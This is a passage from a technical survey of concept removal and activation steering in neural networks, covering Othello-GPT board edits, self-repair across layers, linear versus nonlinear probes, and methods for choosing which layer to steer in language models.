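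They used INLP to remove each property from the last layer's summary token, until linear probes predicted it no better than chance. In a RoBERTa model that answered 79.8% of the questions correctly, removing either property changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, and removing both raised it by 0.3. The usual interpretation would be that the model uses neither property, even though the two determine the answer. When they then removed the directions for the answer itself, probe accuracy fell from 78% to 41%, but the model's accuracy fell by only 1.6 points.

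Rozanova and colleagues blame redundancy: the probes remove a few directions from a state that has many. There is a further puzzle, because they describe the classifier that reads the summary token as linear. A linear classifier that still gets 78% right is itself a linear probe with 78% accuracy, so either the probes missed information that was there or the model's classifier isn't linear. (The standard RoBERTa classifier does have a nonlinear hidden layer.)

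Keeping only the directions found by INLP and deleting everything else was more informative than deleting those directions. Accuracy rose steeply with the number of directions kept for the relation between the phrases, or for both properties combined. For the direction of inference, accuracy rose little faster than with any other directions. As few as three random directions could match the full model or do far worse, so one random draw is not an adequate control.

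None of these edits sets a new value, so the study cannot say whether correcting a wrong relation would correct the answer.

### How each comparison fixes strength and layer

| Comparison | Strength | Site |
|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues | One value in the main results | Each layer in turn, at the blank |
| *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* | Most reliable value for each method and layer | Each layer in turn, at the blank; output tested at the last layer only |
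| Khorasani and colleagues | One value for HDMI, two or three for its rivals | Last layer, last token |
| Wu and colleagues | Best of 14 for each method and concept | Two layers per model, every token |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Best of 20 for each feature | Two layers, every token |
| Rozanova and colleagues | Complete removal | Last layer, summary token |

A comparison at one layer ranks methods only at that layer. HDMI beat AlterRep and the gradient attacks at the last layer, but in BERT the attacks worked best at much earlier layers. The choice of layer can also matter more than the choice of method. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference of means scored 0.297 for steering at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20, where it beat the autoencoder feature by only 0.027.

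Uneven tuning is a problem for the HDMI comparison in particular. Khorasani and colleagues tried limits of 0.5, 1 and 10 for the gradient attacks. The BERT study tried 29 limits from 0.005 to 5 and found that 0.112 worked best at the last layer. Hidden states differ in scale between models, so the right limit for Llama may be larger, but three values are too few to tell whether the attacks lost because they were too strong.

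AxBench tuned its methods much more evenly, but it ranks directions, not rules for how far to move. Its main comparison applied each direction as a fixed shift, the same for every token. The probe normal did badly under that rule, and it might do better or worse if each state moved only as far as a target score requires. None of the six studies tests that closed-form edit or its covariance-aware version.

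Comparing methods across a range of strengths avoids relying on a single one. Wu and colleagues varied the strength and plotted how strongly the concept appeared against how well the answer still followed the instruction. Increasing the strength always made the models worse at following instructions. At every level of instruction-following, ReFT-r1 gave the highest concept score, so its lead over the other directions does not depend on which strength a user picks from that range.

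## Board edits in an Othello-playing transformer: repeating the edit at later layers

Most of the comparisons above edited one layer at a time and let later layers compute from the new value. Those later layers can undo the edit. In the best-known example, a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, experimenters had to repeat the edit at every following layer.

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an 8×8 board. Players take turns placing a disc of their own colour. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. All trapped discs then change colour. A disc can flip many times in a game, so the list of moves doesn't directly show its current colour.

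Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token names the square where a player put a disc. The model learned only to predict the next move, without being given the rules or the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. They also chose one of the four possible first moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. That version's error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the accuracy.

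To test whether the model tracks the board, the researchers trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty from the hidden state at the latest move. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of the squares at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified 11.3% at layer 1, 3.4% at layer 4 and 1.7% at layer 7. On a network with random weights, both kinds of probe misclassified at least 25%.

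### The procedure

Suppose the experimenters want to change the disc on one square from white to black. They proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the moves so far, up to a chosen starting layer.
2. Take the hidden state x at the last token, which is the most recent move.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss L between the probe's output and the altered board, and take several gradient steps, x ← x − α ∂L/∂x, where α is the step size.
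4. Put the edited vector back and run the next layer.
5. Edit the last token's vector again at that layer, and continue in this way up to layer 8, from which the model predicts the next move.

Like the search by Tucker and colleagues, this procedure has no distance penalty. Li, Hopkins and colleagues found that the optimiser, step size and number of steps made little difference, and that penalising changes to the other 63 squares didn't clearly help. With edits starting at layer 5, the average error was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it.

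### Errors before and after the edit

The rules of Othello determine exactly which moves are legal on the altered board, so this test is stricter than most in the earlier sections. If the altered board allows N moves, the experimenters take the model's N most probable moves and count the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that are missing. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so it adds 2 to the count.

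| Altered boards (1,000 of each) | Average error without an edit | With edits at layers 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal play can reach them | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Legal play cannot reach them | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Since any mistake adds at least 2, an average of 0.12 means the model made no mistake on at least 94% of the reachable boards and at least 97% of the unreachable ones. No sequence of moves in the training data could have led to an unreachable board, so the model must have computed the legal moves from the edited hidden states.

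Li, Hopkins and colleagues also edited each square in turn and recorded how the probability of a chosen move changed. The squares with a large effect were almost always those that made the move legal. Changing the colour of a trapped disc sometimes had no effect, which was correct because the move also trapped discs along another line and so remained legal.

Layer 4 was the best starting layer in the main results, although an appendix gives layer 5. Starting earlier means editing layers that don't yet represent the board reliably, so the probe's gradient is a poor guide there. Starting near the end also worked less well because, although the probes decoded the altered board, too few layers remained to compute its legal moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that editing even a single layer reduced the errors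 in this experiment, though less than editing several.

### Why the old colour came back

In one published example, the experimenters flipped the disc on square C4 at layer 5. The probe at layer 5 then gave the new colour, but the probe at layer 6 gave the old one again. When they repeated the flip at the following layers, the old colour stopped returning.

The old colour probably comes from the earlier moves. The edit leaves the hidden states of all earlier tokens unchanged, and the last token can still attend to them. A later layer can therefore recompute the original board and write the old colour back into the residual stream.

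A toy calculation shows why the timing matters. Suppose a white square has a score of −2 and the edit raises it to 2. Each later layer then moves the score three quarters of the way back to −2. Layers 6 to 8 all use the score they receive to work out the legal moves.

| Where the edit is made | Score layer 6 receives | Score layer 7 receives | Score layer 8 receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | −2 | −2 | −2 |
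| After layer 5 | 2 | −1 | −1.75 |
| After layers 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After layer 8 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

With a single edit after layer 5, layer 6 receives the new colour, but layers 7 and 8 still receive the old one. An edit after layer 8 is too late to affect any of these layers.

### Self-repair in language models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, documented a related kind of restoration in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave it factual prompts, such as one asking which sport an athlete plays, and replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output on a different prompt. They then measured each layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's original answer. When they replaced layer 18's output, layer 20 contributed substantially more.

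The effect is named after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads, but the model compensated only partially. Dropout, which would have trained the model to cope with missing parts, was not the cause, because the developers had not used it.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) suggest two possible reasons why Othello edits need several layers. One is self-repair, and the other is that information from earlier layers remains in the residual stream alongside the edit, much as BERT stored several copies of sentence structure.

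The comparison with self-repair is limited because McGrath and colleagues removed a layer's normal contribution, whereas the Othello edit inserts a well-formed but different value. The old colour could also return without any compensation. Suppose a square's score is −1, the edit raises it to 1, and layer 6 normally adds −2 as it refines the board. If layer 6 still adds −2 after the edit, the score falls back to −1 even though the layer has not reacted to the edit. Probe readings alone don't distinguish this from active correction, but comparing layer 6's output with and without the edit would.

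Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, made that kind of comparison in large language models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to write a vector that partly opposed the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes restored part of it, especially early in the network.

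The next layer corrects shifts along some directions but not others, so two edits of equal length can have very different effects one layer later. For a small shift δ along a suitable direction, the stream after the next layer contains about (1 + λ)δ. In the toy calculation, λ is −0.75. Among the strongest directions in the previous layer's output, Patrawala and colleagues found one cluster near λ = −1, where the next layer cancels the shift, and another near 0.5, where it amplifies the shift by half. They propose steering along directions that the next layer doesn't cancel, but have not tested this.

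Their experiments scaled a layer's own output and didn't use probe-based edits. They also found no such correction in GPT-2, whose architecture Othello-GPT shares, so this mechanism may not be what restores the discs.

### Editing every token at one layer

If the edit has to be repeated because the earlier tokens are left unedited, editing every token at a single layer might be enough. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who worked on the original experiment, consider this possible but say no one has invented the technique yet. One difficulty is deciding what the earlier tokens' hidden states should contain, because they represent the board at earlier points in the game and an unreachable board has no legal history.

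Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) provide some indirect support for the idea in *MetaOthello*. They trained a model on ordinary Othello and on a version with scrambled names for the squares. A single rotation largely converted the model's hidden states for one version into those for the other. When they applied the rotation at one layer during an ordinary game, the model predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled version almost perfectly. This worked at every layer except the last.

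If they rotated the vectors at every token, as their description suggests, the later layers had no unrotated moves they could use to restore the original names. Renaming every square by a rotation is still a much simpler change than changing the colour of one disc.

### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

The linear probes failed in the original experiment because the labels recorded each disc's colour. Othello-GPT alternately predicts moves for black and white. The same rules apply to both, so the model only needs to track which discs belong to the player about to move. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from that player's point of view, linear probes became almost perfect.

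In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) reached the same conclusion with a model they trained. The table compares their linear probes with the nonlinear ones from the original experiment.

| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 75.7% | 75.7% | 75.6% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 88.7% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
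| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.8% | 97.1% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The 75% in the first row is roughly what a probe would score if it identified every empty square and picked the colour of the rest at random, since about half of all squares are empty. The linear probes for black and white may therefore have learned little about colour.

To see why, let m be positive for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and negative for an opponent's disc. Let t be positive on black's turns and negative on white's. The disc is black when m and t have the same sign. No linear probe can detect whether the signs match, as in the earlier example of a curved probe.

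The labels also determine how to make the edit. Making a disc black requires raising m on black's turns and lowering it on white's. No fixed vector can do both, but gradient steps on a nonlinear probe can. In this toy version, these steps would also change t, which could change the apparent colour of every other disc. Making a disc "mine" always requires raising m, so adding a fixed vector is enough.

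Nanda and colleagues tested this on the original model. At each layer, they added a multiple of the probe's vector for the desired label to the residual stream. They also tried erasing a disc by adding the vector for "empty".

| Edit | Average error after flipping a disc | Average error after erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient steps on the nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
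| Adding the linear probe's vector | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The simple addition did at least as well as gradient descent. It also succeeded at erasing discs, which is striking because the prompt still contains the move that filled the square, and a filled square never becomes empty in a real game.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board from simpler information in the hidden state. The original edits were already evidence against this, because the model turns the edited state into moves without using the probe. The linear results make it even less plausible, because a linear probe only takes a weighted sum and so can do little computation of its own.

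If a nonlinear probe is much more accurate than a linear one, that is a reason to reconsider how the concept is defined before choosing a more complicated editing algorithm. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravity.

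A better definition didn't remove the need for repetition. Nanda and colleagues still had to edit enough layers before the predictions changed.

The model also represents which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" vector for one of those squares from the hidden state reduced the average error from 1.69 to 0.49. The model therefore uses this concept too, but editing it changed the predictions less completely than editing "mine" and "yours" did.

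### Single-layer edits and late games

Hazineh and colleagues edited only one layer at a time. They used an approximate inverse of the linear probe to build a hidden state for the altered board, then compared the output scores with those for a game that really had that board. The edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. At the last two layers they had no apparent effect, although the probes there were 99.5% accurate. Probes could also read the board in a one-layer model, but edits didn't change the moves as intended.

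A single edit can therefore sometimes have some effect without being repeated at later layers. Hazineh and colleagues measured similarity between output scores over 50 games and didn't count wrong moves, so their results don't show whether a single edit can be as accurate as repeated ones.

The model may rely on simpler cues late in the game, when few empty squares remain. Nanda and colleagues found evidence for this: after about move 30, the correct legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. Yet their repeated edits still reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11 on 1,000 late positions. The model evidently still uses its representation of the board late in the game, even if it has another way to find legal moves.

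### Other models, rules and games

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all seven learned the board's layout, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that needed no labelled boards. This is further evidence that models represent the board, but it doesn't show that edits would work in all seven.

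In chess, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) trained linear probes on the final layer and labelled pieces by absolute colour, as the original Othello study did. Labels relative to the player about to move are also worth trying when editing a chess model through such probes. The choice of labels can matter a lot in Othello, and testing it in chess requires only a second round of probe training.

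Chawla and colleagues trained models on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost two trapped discs in a line, and in another, it removes trapped discs from the board. Vectors from probes for ordinary Othello changed the predicted moves in these variants nearly as well as vectors from probes trained on the variants. As in the earlier work, they added the vectors at all eight layers. They warn that this edit may be stronger than necessary, and they leave open how much later layers compensate for a single edit.

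In one experiment, Chawla and colleagues avoided repeating the edit by adding a vector at a single layer instead of editing squares. The vector represents the difference between ordinary Othello and the variant that removes discs. Some move sequences are legal in both games, and on longer ones the model computed mainly the ordinary board. Adding the vector at layer 2 or 3 strongly shifted the predictions towards moves that are legal in the variant, although the effect weakened as the game went on. After the edit at layer 2, a layer-5 probe read the variant's board with 77.4% accuracy, up from 67.1%, so the layers in between had begun to compute that board without further edits. Adding the corresponding vector at layer 5 had almost no effect on the predicted moves.

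## Choosing the layer to edit in language models

The Othello edits worked best when they started in the middle of the network. Edits to language models similarly depend on depth. A shift that changes the output when applied at one layer may do nothing when applied ten layers later.

A toy network that judges film reviews shows why. Its residual stream has four entries, which its four layers fill in turn:

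- Layer 1 writes p, which is 1 if the review contains "good" and −1 if it contains "bad". It also writes n, which is −1 if "not" comes before that word and 1 otherwise.
- Layer 2 writes the sentiment, c = p × n.
- Layer 3 does unrelated work.
- Layer 4 reads c and writes 2c to the output entry. The network recommends the film if the result is positive.

For "The film was not good", p is 1, n is −1, c is −1 and the output is −2. Suppose a fifth of all reviews contain "not". We try to make this review positive by adding 2 to whichever entry the probe reads.

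| Edit made after | Entry the probe reads | Probe accuracy | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | p | 80% | −6 |
| Layer 2 | c | 100% | 2 |
| Layer 3 | c | 100% | 2 |
| Layer 4 | c | 100% | −2 |

After layer 1, the model has not yet computed the sentiment. The best linear probe there reads p, which matches the sentiment in four out of five reviews. Raising p makes "good" stronger, but layer 2 then reverses it, so the edit moves the sentiment in the wrong direction. After layer 4, the probe is still perfect, but the only layer that uses c has already run, so changing c there has no effect.

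The concept's reading window runs from the layer that computes it to the last layer that reads it. In a real model, many layers may read the same concept, so an edit partway through the window affects only the layers that have yet to read it. The edit may also fade if later layers restore the old value, as they did in Othello. *Stories in Space* (2026) chose layer 9 because its probes were about as accurate there as anywhere, but a single-layer edit to "happiness" changed the probes' readings for only a few layers and did not change the model's behaviour. Editing a range of layers carried the change through to the output.

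### Accuracy and effect, layer by layer

A probe can still detect a concept in layers well past the end of the window, so its accuracy can't show where the window ends. Accuracy may also differ little between the layers before that point. When Sadeghi and Becker fitted probes for sentiment and truthfulness at different depths, the probes' quality varied little from three eighths of the way through the model onward. For truthfulness in Qwen, the probe at the layer they had used for steering had an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.967 at the best layer.

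Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, plotted accuracy and effect by layer for three models that accept text, sound and images. At each layer, they computed the difference between the average hidden state for an emotion and the average for neutral examples, then removed the two directions in which all the states vary most. They scaled the result to 12% of the hidden state's length and added it to the hidden state while the model wrote. A separate classifier rated the emotion in the text. The table shows where each curve peaked, counting layers from 0.

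| Model | Number of layers | Most accurate probe | Strongest edit | Correlation between accuracy and effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | Layer 27 | Layer 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | Layer 25 | Layer 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | Layer 10 | Layer 19 | 0.36 |

Editing Qwen at layer 18 raised the probability of joy by 0.19, while editing in the first six or last three layers barely raised it. The effects were much smaller for anger, which peaked at layer 17, and sadness, which peaked at layer 20.

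The paper's main result is that editing in the right zone is about 26 times stronger than editing at the probe's best layer, but this compares four edited layers with one. When only one layer is edited in each case, the ratio is about seven (0.15 at layer 18 against 0.02 at layer 27), and the confidence interval for layer 18 on those 30 prompts just includes zero. The accuracy curve for Qwen is also unusual because it comes from probes trained on sound or images and tested on text, and an ordinary text probe might peak at a different layer. The correlations are all positive, so accuracy is somewhat useful for choosing a layer, probably because it rules out layers where the model hasn't computed the concept yet.

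Results in other models are mixed. In the speech recogniser Whisper, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found a near-zero rank correlation between how accurately a probe predicted a speaker's sex and how much steering helped. The probe was most accurate at layer index 9, and steering helped most at layer index 23. But for speakers' age in another speech model, HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64 and the two best layers were adjacent.

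Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which multiplies each layer's hidden state by the output weights as if that layer were the last, to find at which layer Qwen's output word is determined. Up to layer 22, the word for the target emotion typically ranked around ten-thousandth in the vocabulary. At layer 23, it jumped to the top two. Edits worked best a few layers before this jump. HDMI, however, succeeds at the last layer because it moves the state along the output words' own weight vectors, whereas a direction averaged from emotional inputs need not line up with any of them.

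Wang and colleagues also tried to predict the curve. For layer l of a model whose last layer is l_max, their formula makes the effect proportional to

max(0, accuracy(l) − θ) × max(0, l_max − l − τ).

The first factor requires the concept to be readable, and the second requires enough layers to remain after the edit. With θ and τ fitted separately to each model, the formula put the peak at the right layer in Qwen, one layer off in Phi-4, and nine layers off in MiniCPM. The Qwen and Phi-4 results are weak support for the formula, because two parameters were fitted to locate only one peak in each model.

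They recommend editing between about 50% and 75% of the way up the model, where all three models peaked (the exact range was 48% to 74%). But adding joy at four layers of MiniCPM, most of them in or near this band, had no detectable effect, so the location of its peak may be largely noise. The band is still a reasonable place to start looking.

### Sweeping the layers

The direct method is to try every layer at several edit strengths on validation examples, keep the best combination of layer and strength, and measure its effect on a separate test set.

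In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) swept 22 layers at five strengths, which took 110 runs for each behaviour in each model. Validating these runs on 50 multiple-choice questions required 5,500 edited answers. For free text, they used 32 prompts, so a judge model had to score 3,520 responses for the behaviour and for fluency. Sweeping combinations of layers is impractical, because there are 4,960 ways to choose three layers out of 32, even before varying the strength.

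A sweep on few examples is also noisy. If an edit's true success rate is 80%, its score on a sample of 50 questions has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. The highest score among 110 such trials is partly due to luck, so the test set has to be separate.

### Scores for separability and consistency

A cheaper approach ranks the layers using only the examples that produced the steering vector. Hundia and colleagues used the discriminability index, d′. At each layer, they projected the hidden states of examples with and without the behaviour onto the line through the two averages, and calculated

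d′ = |m₁ − m₀| / √((v₁ + v₀)/2),

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of the two groups along the line and v₁ and v₀ are their variances. If the averages are 4 apart and the variances are 1 and 4, d′ is about 2.5. Unlike accuracy, d′ keeps rising after the groups have stopped overlapping, so it can still rank layers at which every probe is perfect. It needs no further runs of the model.

They tested it on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B with five behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. One shortcut was to edit the layer with the highest d′. The other was to try the top three layers and keep the one that did best on validation examples. The table gives the median share of the full sweep's improvement that each shortcut recovered.

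| Task and tokens used to compute the vector | Top layer (5 runs) | Best of top three (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer token | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Some failures don't show up in the medians. On multiple-choice questions about rewards, Llama chose the quick reward 68% of the time without an edit, 86% with the top-ranked layer, 92% with the best of three and 100% with the full sweep. The main results also lack a comparison with three layers picked at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the recovery is due to d′ and how much to trying three layers at five strengths.

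*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) describes LayerNavigator, an earlier selector by Sun, Peng and colleagues that adds a second measure and scores each layer as D + C. D is the share of the variance along the steering direction that lies between the two groups. C measures consistency across matched pairs of examples. Each pair gives a difference vector, the hidden state with the behaviour minus the one without it, and C is the average cosine between these vectors and the steering vector.

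If the two groups are the same size and D and d′ are computed from the same hidden states, D equals d′²/(d′² + 4), so both measures rank the layers in the same order. LayerNavigator's ranking can differ from that order only because of C.

### TopoSteer: the spread of the differences

Nguyen and colleagues argue that both terms miss how far apart the individual differences lie. Their selector, TopoSteer, works as follows:

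1. Run the model on matched pairs of examples, one with the trait and one without, and save the hidden state at the last token of each, at every layer.
2. At each layer, standardise every entry of the hidden states to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Subtract the two states in each pair. The result is one displacement per pair.
4. Treat the displacements as points and compute their minimum spanning tree, the set of straight links that connects all the points with the smallest total length. This length is the layer's score.
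5. Pick the K layers with the highest scores, and add to each its ordinary steering vector, the average of the unstandardised differences.

Suppose the displacements at layer A are (3, 0), (3, 1) and (3, 2), and those at layer B are (0, 1), (3, 1) and (6, 1). Both sets average (3, 1). The tree has length 2 at layer A and 6 at layer B, so TopoSteer picks B. LayerNavigator's consistency term favors A, with a value of 0.97 compared with 0.77 for B.

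It seems odd to prefer the layer where the examples agree less. Nguyen and colleagues prove that scaling up the variation between examples, with the two averages held fixed, enlarges the tree in proportion and lowers D. For example, doubling the variation can double the tree and lower D from 0.5 to 0.2. The theorem shows that the two scores can rank layers in opposite orders, but not that TopoSteer's order is better for steering. Adding the same vector to every displacement leaves the tree unchanged, so the score does not measure the steering vector itself. Separation between the groups affects the score only through the standardisation in step 2, where greater separation lowers it. In principle, a layer that does not represent the trait at all could score higher than one that represents it clearly.

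The evidence for TopoSteer is therefore experimental. The experiments tested six personality-like traits, such as conscientiousness, with yes-or-no questions. They used about 700 pairs to compute vectors and scores, and 100 questions for evaluation. The baselines were LayerNavigator, D alone and random layers. A variant of TopoSteer first scales every displacement to length 1. The table shows the probability of the trait-matching answer, averaged over the traits and over edits to one, two and three layers at once.

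| Selector | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 66.7% | 77.6% | 64.3% | 85.2% | 82.7% | 75.3% |
| Random layers | 73.1% | 83.2% | 62.5% | 85.5% | 83.0% | 77.5% |
| Separability (D) alone | 76.5% | 81.8% | 59.1% | 85.8% | 82.4% | 77.1% |
| LayerNavigator | 76.8% | 84.2% | 64.9% | 85.6% | 82.8% | 78.8% |
| TopoSteer | 78.2% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 78.9% |
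| TopoSteer, unit length | 77.2% | 84.8% | 76.4% | 85.6% | 83.5% | 81.5% |

The paper reports that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied one and lost four, counting the better of TopoSteer's two variants each time. The standard variant alone won seven, tied one and lost seven. The unit-length variant won ten, but nearly all of its lead in the average comes from Qwen 3B. The unit-length variant also discards the lengths of the displacements, although the paper criticizes the consistency measure for using only directions.

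For conscientiousness in Qwen 3B, LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23, and the trait-matching answer had a probability of 51.6%. The unit-length version chose the last three layers, 33 to 35, and the probability was 84.9%. Those layers are far above the band that Wang and colleagues recommend. However, the task only needs a one-word answer, and a fixed vector added at the very end shifts the balance between "Yes" and "No" by nearly the same amount for every question. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting a general bias towards one of the two words.

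Randomly chosen layers did slightly better than layers chosen by separability alone. This seems to contradict the results for d′, but the two studies used the scores differently. Nguyen and colleagues edited the top-ranked layers at a single strength, without checking the result. Hundia and colleagues left out the first ten layers, tried five strengths at each candidate layer, and chose among the top three by testing them. Separability appears to be better for narrowing down the candidates than for choosing the final layer.

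TopoSteer needs matched pairs, and Nguyen and colleagues tested it only with steering vectors that average the differences within each pair. The yes-or-no format splits the displacements into two clusters, depending on whether "Yes" or "No" matches the trait. The method therefore reports the share of the tree's length in its longest link. A large share suggests that the score mostly measures the gap between the clusters.

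### Where to Steer: a layer for each input

All these selectors choose the same layers for every input. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) uses a tiny network to show that one layer may not be best for every input. The network replaces negative numbers with zero between its first and second layers. The steering vectors are (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2. The desired behaviour increases with the first entry of the hidden state at layer 2. A moderate second entry reduces the behaviour, and a large one increases it.

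One input has the state (1, −32) at layer 1. Editing it there gives (2, −38), which becomes (2, 0) at layer 2, and raises the behaviour score from 1 to 3. Editing at layer 2 instead gives (2, 4) and lowers the score to 0. For another input, with the state (1, 16) and a score of 1, editing at layer 1 lowers the score to 0, while editing at layer 2 raises it to 6.

Their method, W2S, learns to predict the best layer from the prompt:

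1. For each training question, edit every layer in turn at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, record the log-probability of the desired answer minus that of the undesired one.
2. Fit a straight line to these differences. Its slope is the question's steerability at that layer. If the differences are −1, 0.5 and 2 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 1.5.
3. Label the question with the layer that has the steepest slope, and drop layers that are never best.
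4. Turn each prompt into a vector with a ready-made text-embedding model, and train a small neural network to predict the label from it.
5. For a new prompt, predict the layer and add that layer's steering vector at the last token.

Gadgil and colleagues compared W2S with the fixed layer that had the highest average steerability. They used 13 sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions on traits such as openness to experience, with 400 questions from each set for training. They tested both approaches with vectors from Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which averages the differences between paired examples, and Learn to Steer (L2S), which trains a small network to produce a separate vector for each input.

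| Model and vector | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, W2S | Questions steered the right way, fixed layer | Questions steered the right way, W2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CAA | 1.26 | 1.50 | 75% | 85% |
| Llama-2-7B, L2S | 2.10 | 2.36 | 90% | 92% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, CAA | 1.49 | 1.68 | 83% | 85% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, L2S | 1.89 | 2.07 | 88% | 92% |

W2S's gains over the fixed layer range from 10% to 19%. With CAA, choosing the best layer for each question in hindsight would have gained 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen, although some of that gain is luck, because it comes from picking the largest of 32 or 40 noisy slopes. W2S also beat the fixed layer on average when the prompt included extra instructions for or against the trait. In the newer Qwen3-32B, it raised CAA's steerability from 0.23 to 0.99.

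The predictor is often wrong, finding the best layer only about 45% of the time for truthful answers to the TruthfulQA questions. Near misses do little harm, because on average a question's second- and third-best layers still work better than the fixed one. Gadgil and colleagues therefore changed the training labels, replacing each question's best layer with whichever of its top two or three was most often the best for other questions. This improved both the predictor and the steering. On TruthfulQA, W2S with L2S raised steerability from 0.89 to 3.18 in Llama but slightly lowered it in Qwen, from 2.72 to 2.58.

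Step 1 takes a lot of compute, with more than 75,000 short runs for one trait across Llama's 32 layers. Gadgil and colleagues count this as no extra compute because their fixed-layer baseline requires the same sweep, but choosing a layer by d′ does not require it. Their preferred embedding model is a commercial service, and the open model BERT gave smaller gains.

### Several layers at once

Gadgil and colleagues extended W2S by editing the two or three layers that the predictor ranked highest, starting with the earliest. On the multiple-choice questions, this improved results with one kind of vector and worsened them with the other.

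| Steerability | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CAA | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.61 |
| Llama-2-7B, L2S | 2.36 | 1.19 | 1.06 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, CAA | 1.68 | 2.09 | 2.06 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, L2S | 2.07 | 1.15 | 1.03 |

For free text, editing more layers usually helped with both. But each extra layer adds a vector, so these comparisons change the total strength of the edit as well as its location.

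*Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why further edits can do harm. An early edit changes the hidden states that later layers produce, so a vector computed from unedited states may no longer suit them. To address this, TopoSteer can optionally run the examples through the edited model after each edit and recompute the vectors and scores before picking the next layer. For the standard version, this recomputation lowered the result in eight of ten comparisons, mostly by less than a percentage point.

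The right number of layers may also depend on the input. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, found that editing the same several layers for every input pushes those that need little steering too far, and the text breaks down. Their method, W2S-Multi, ranks the layers for each prompt, then tries short edited runs and uses no more layers than necessary. In a comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, it averaged 81.3% on the six traits, against 78.9% for standard TopoSteer, but took about twice as long (15.9 minutes against 8.4). The comparison left out the unit-length version of TopoSteer, which had averaged 81.5%.

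### When the probe and the edit use different tensors

An edit can also fail at a well-chosen layer because of a coding mistake. Many language models normalise the hidden state after the last layer, typically by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries and rescaling each entry by a learned weight. Software that saves hidden states may store the final one after normalisation, while code that edits the last layer's output changes the vector before normalisation. An edit computed from the saved state would then be applied to a different vector.

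Suppose the last layer produces (30, 40). The root mean square is 35.4, so the normalised vector is (0.85, 1.13), ignoring the learned weights. This vector has length 1.4, and an edit computed from a probe trained on such vectors might have length 1. The original vector has length 50, so adding that edit to it would be a change of only 2%.

Layer numbers can also be ambiguous, because a saved list of hidden states often begins with the initial embedding. Counting from zero, item 9 is then the output of the ninth layer, which many programs call layer 8. *Stories in Space* notes an off-by-one error of this kind in its own plot titles.

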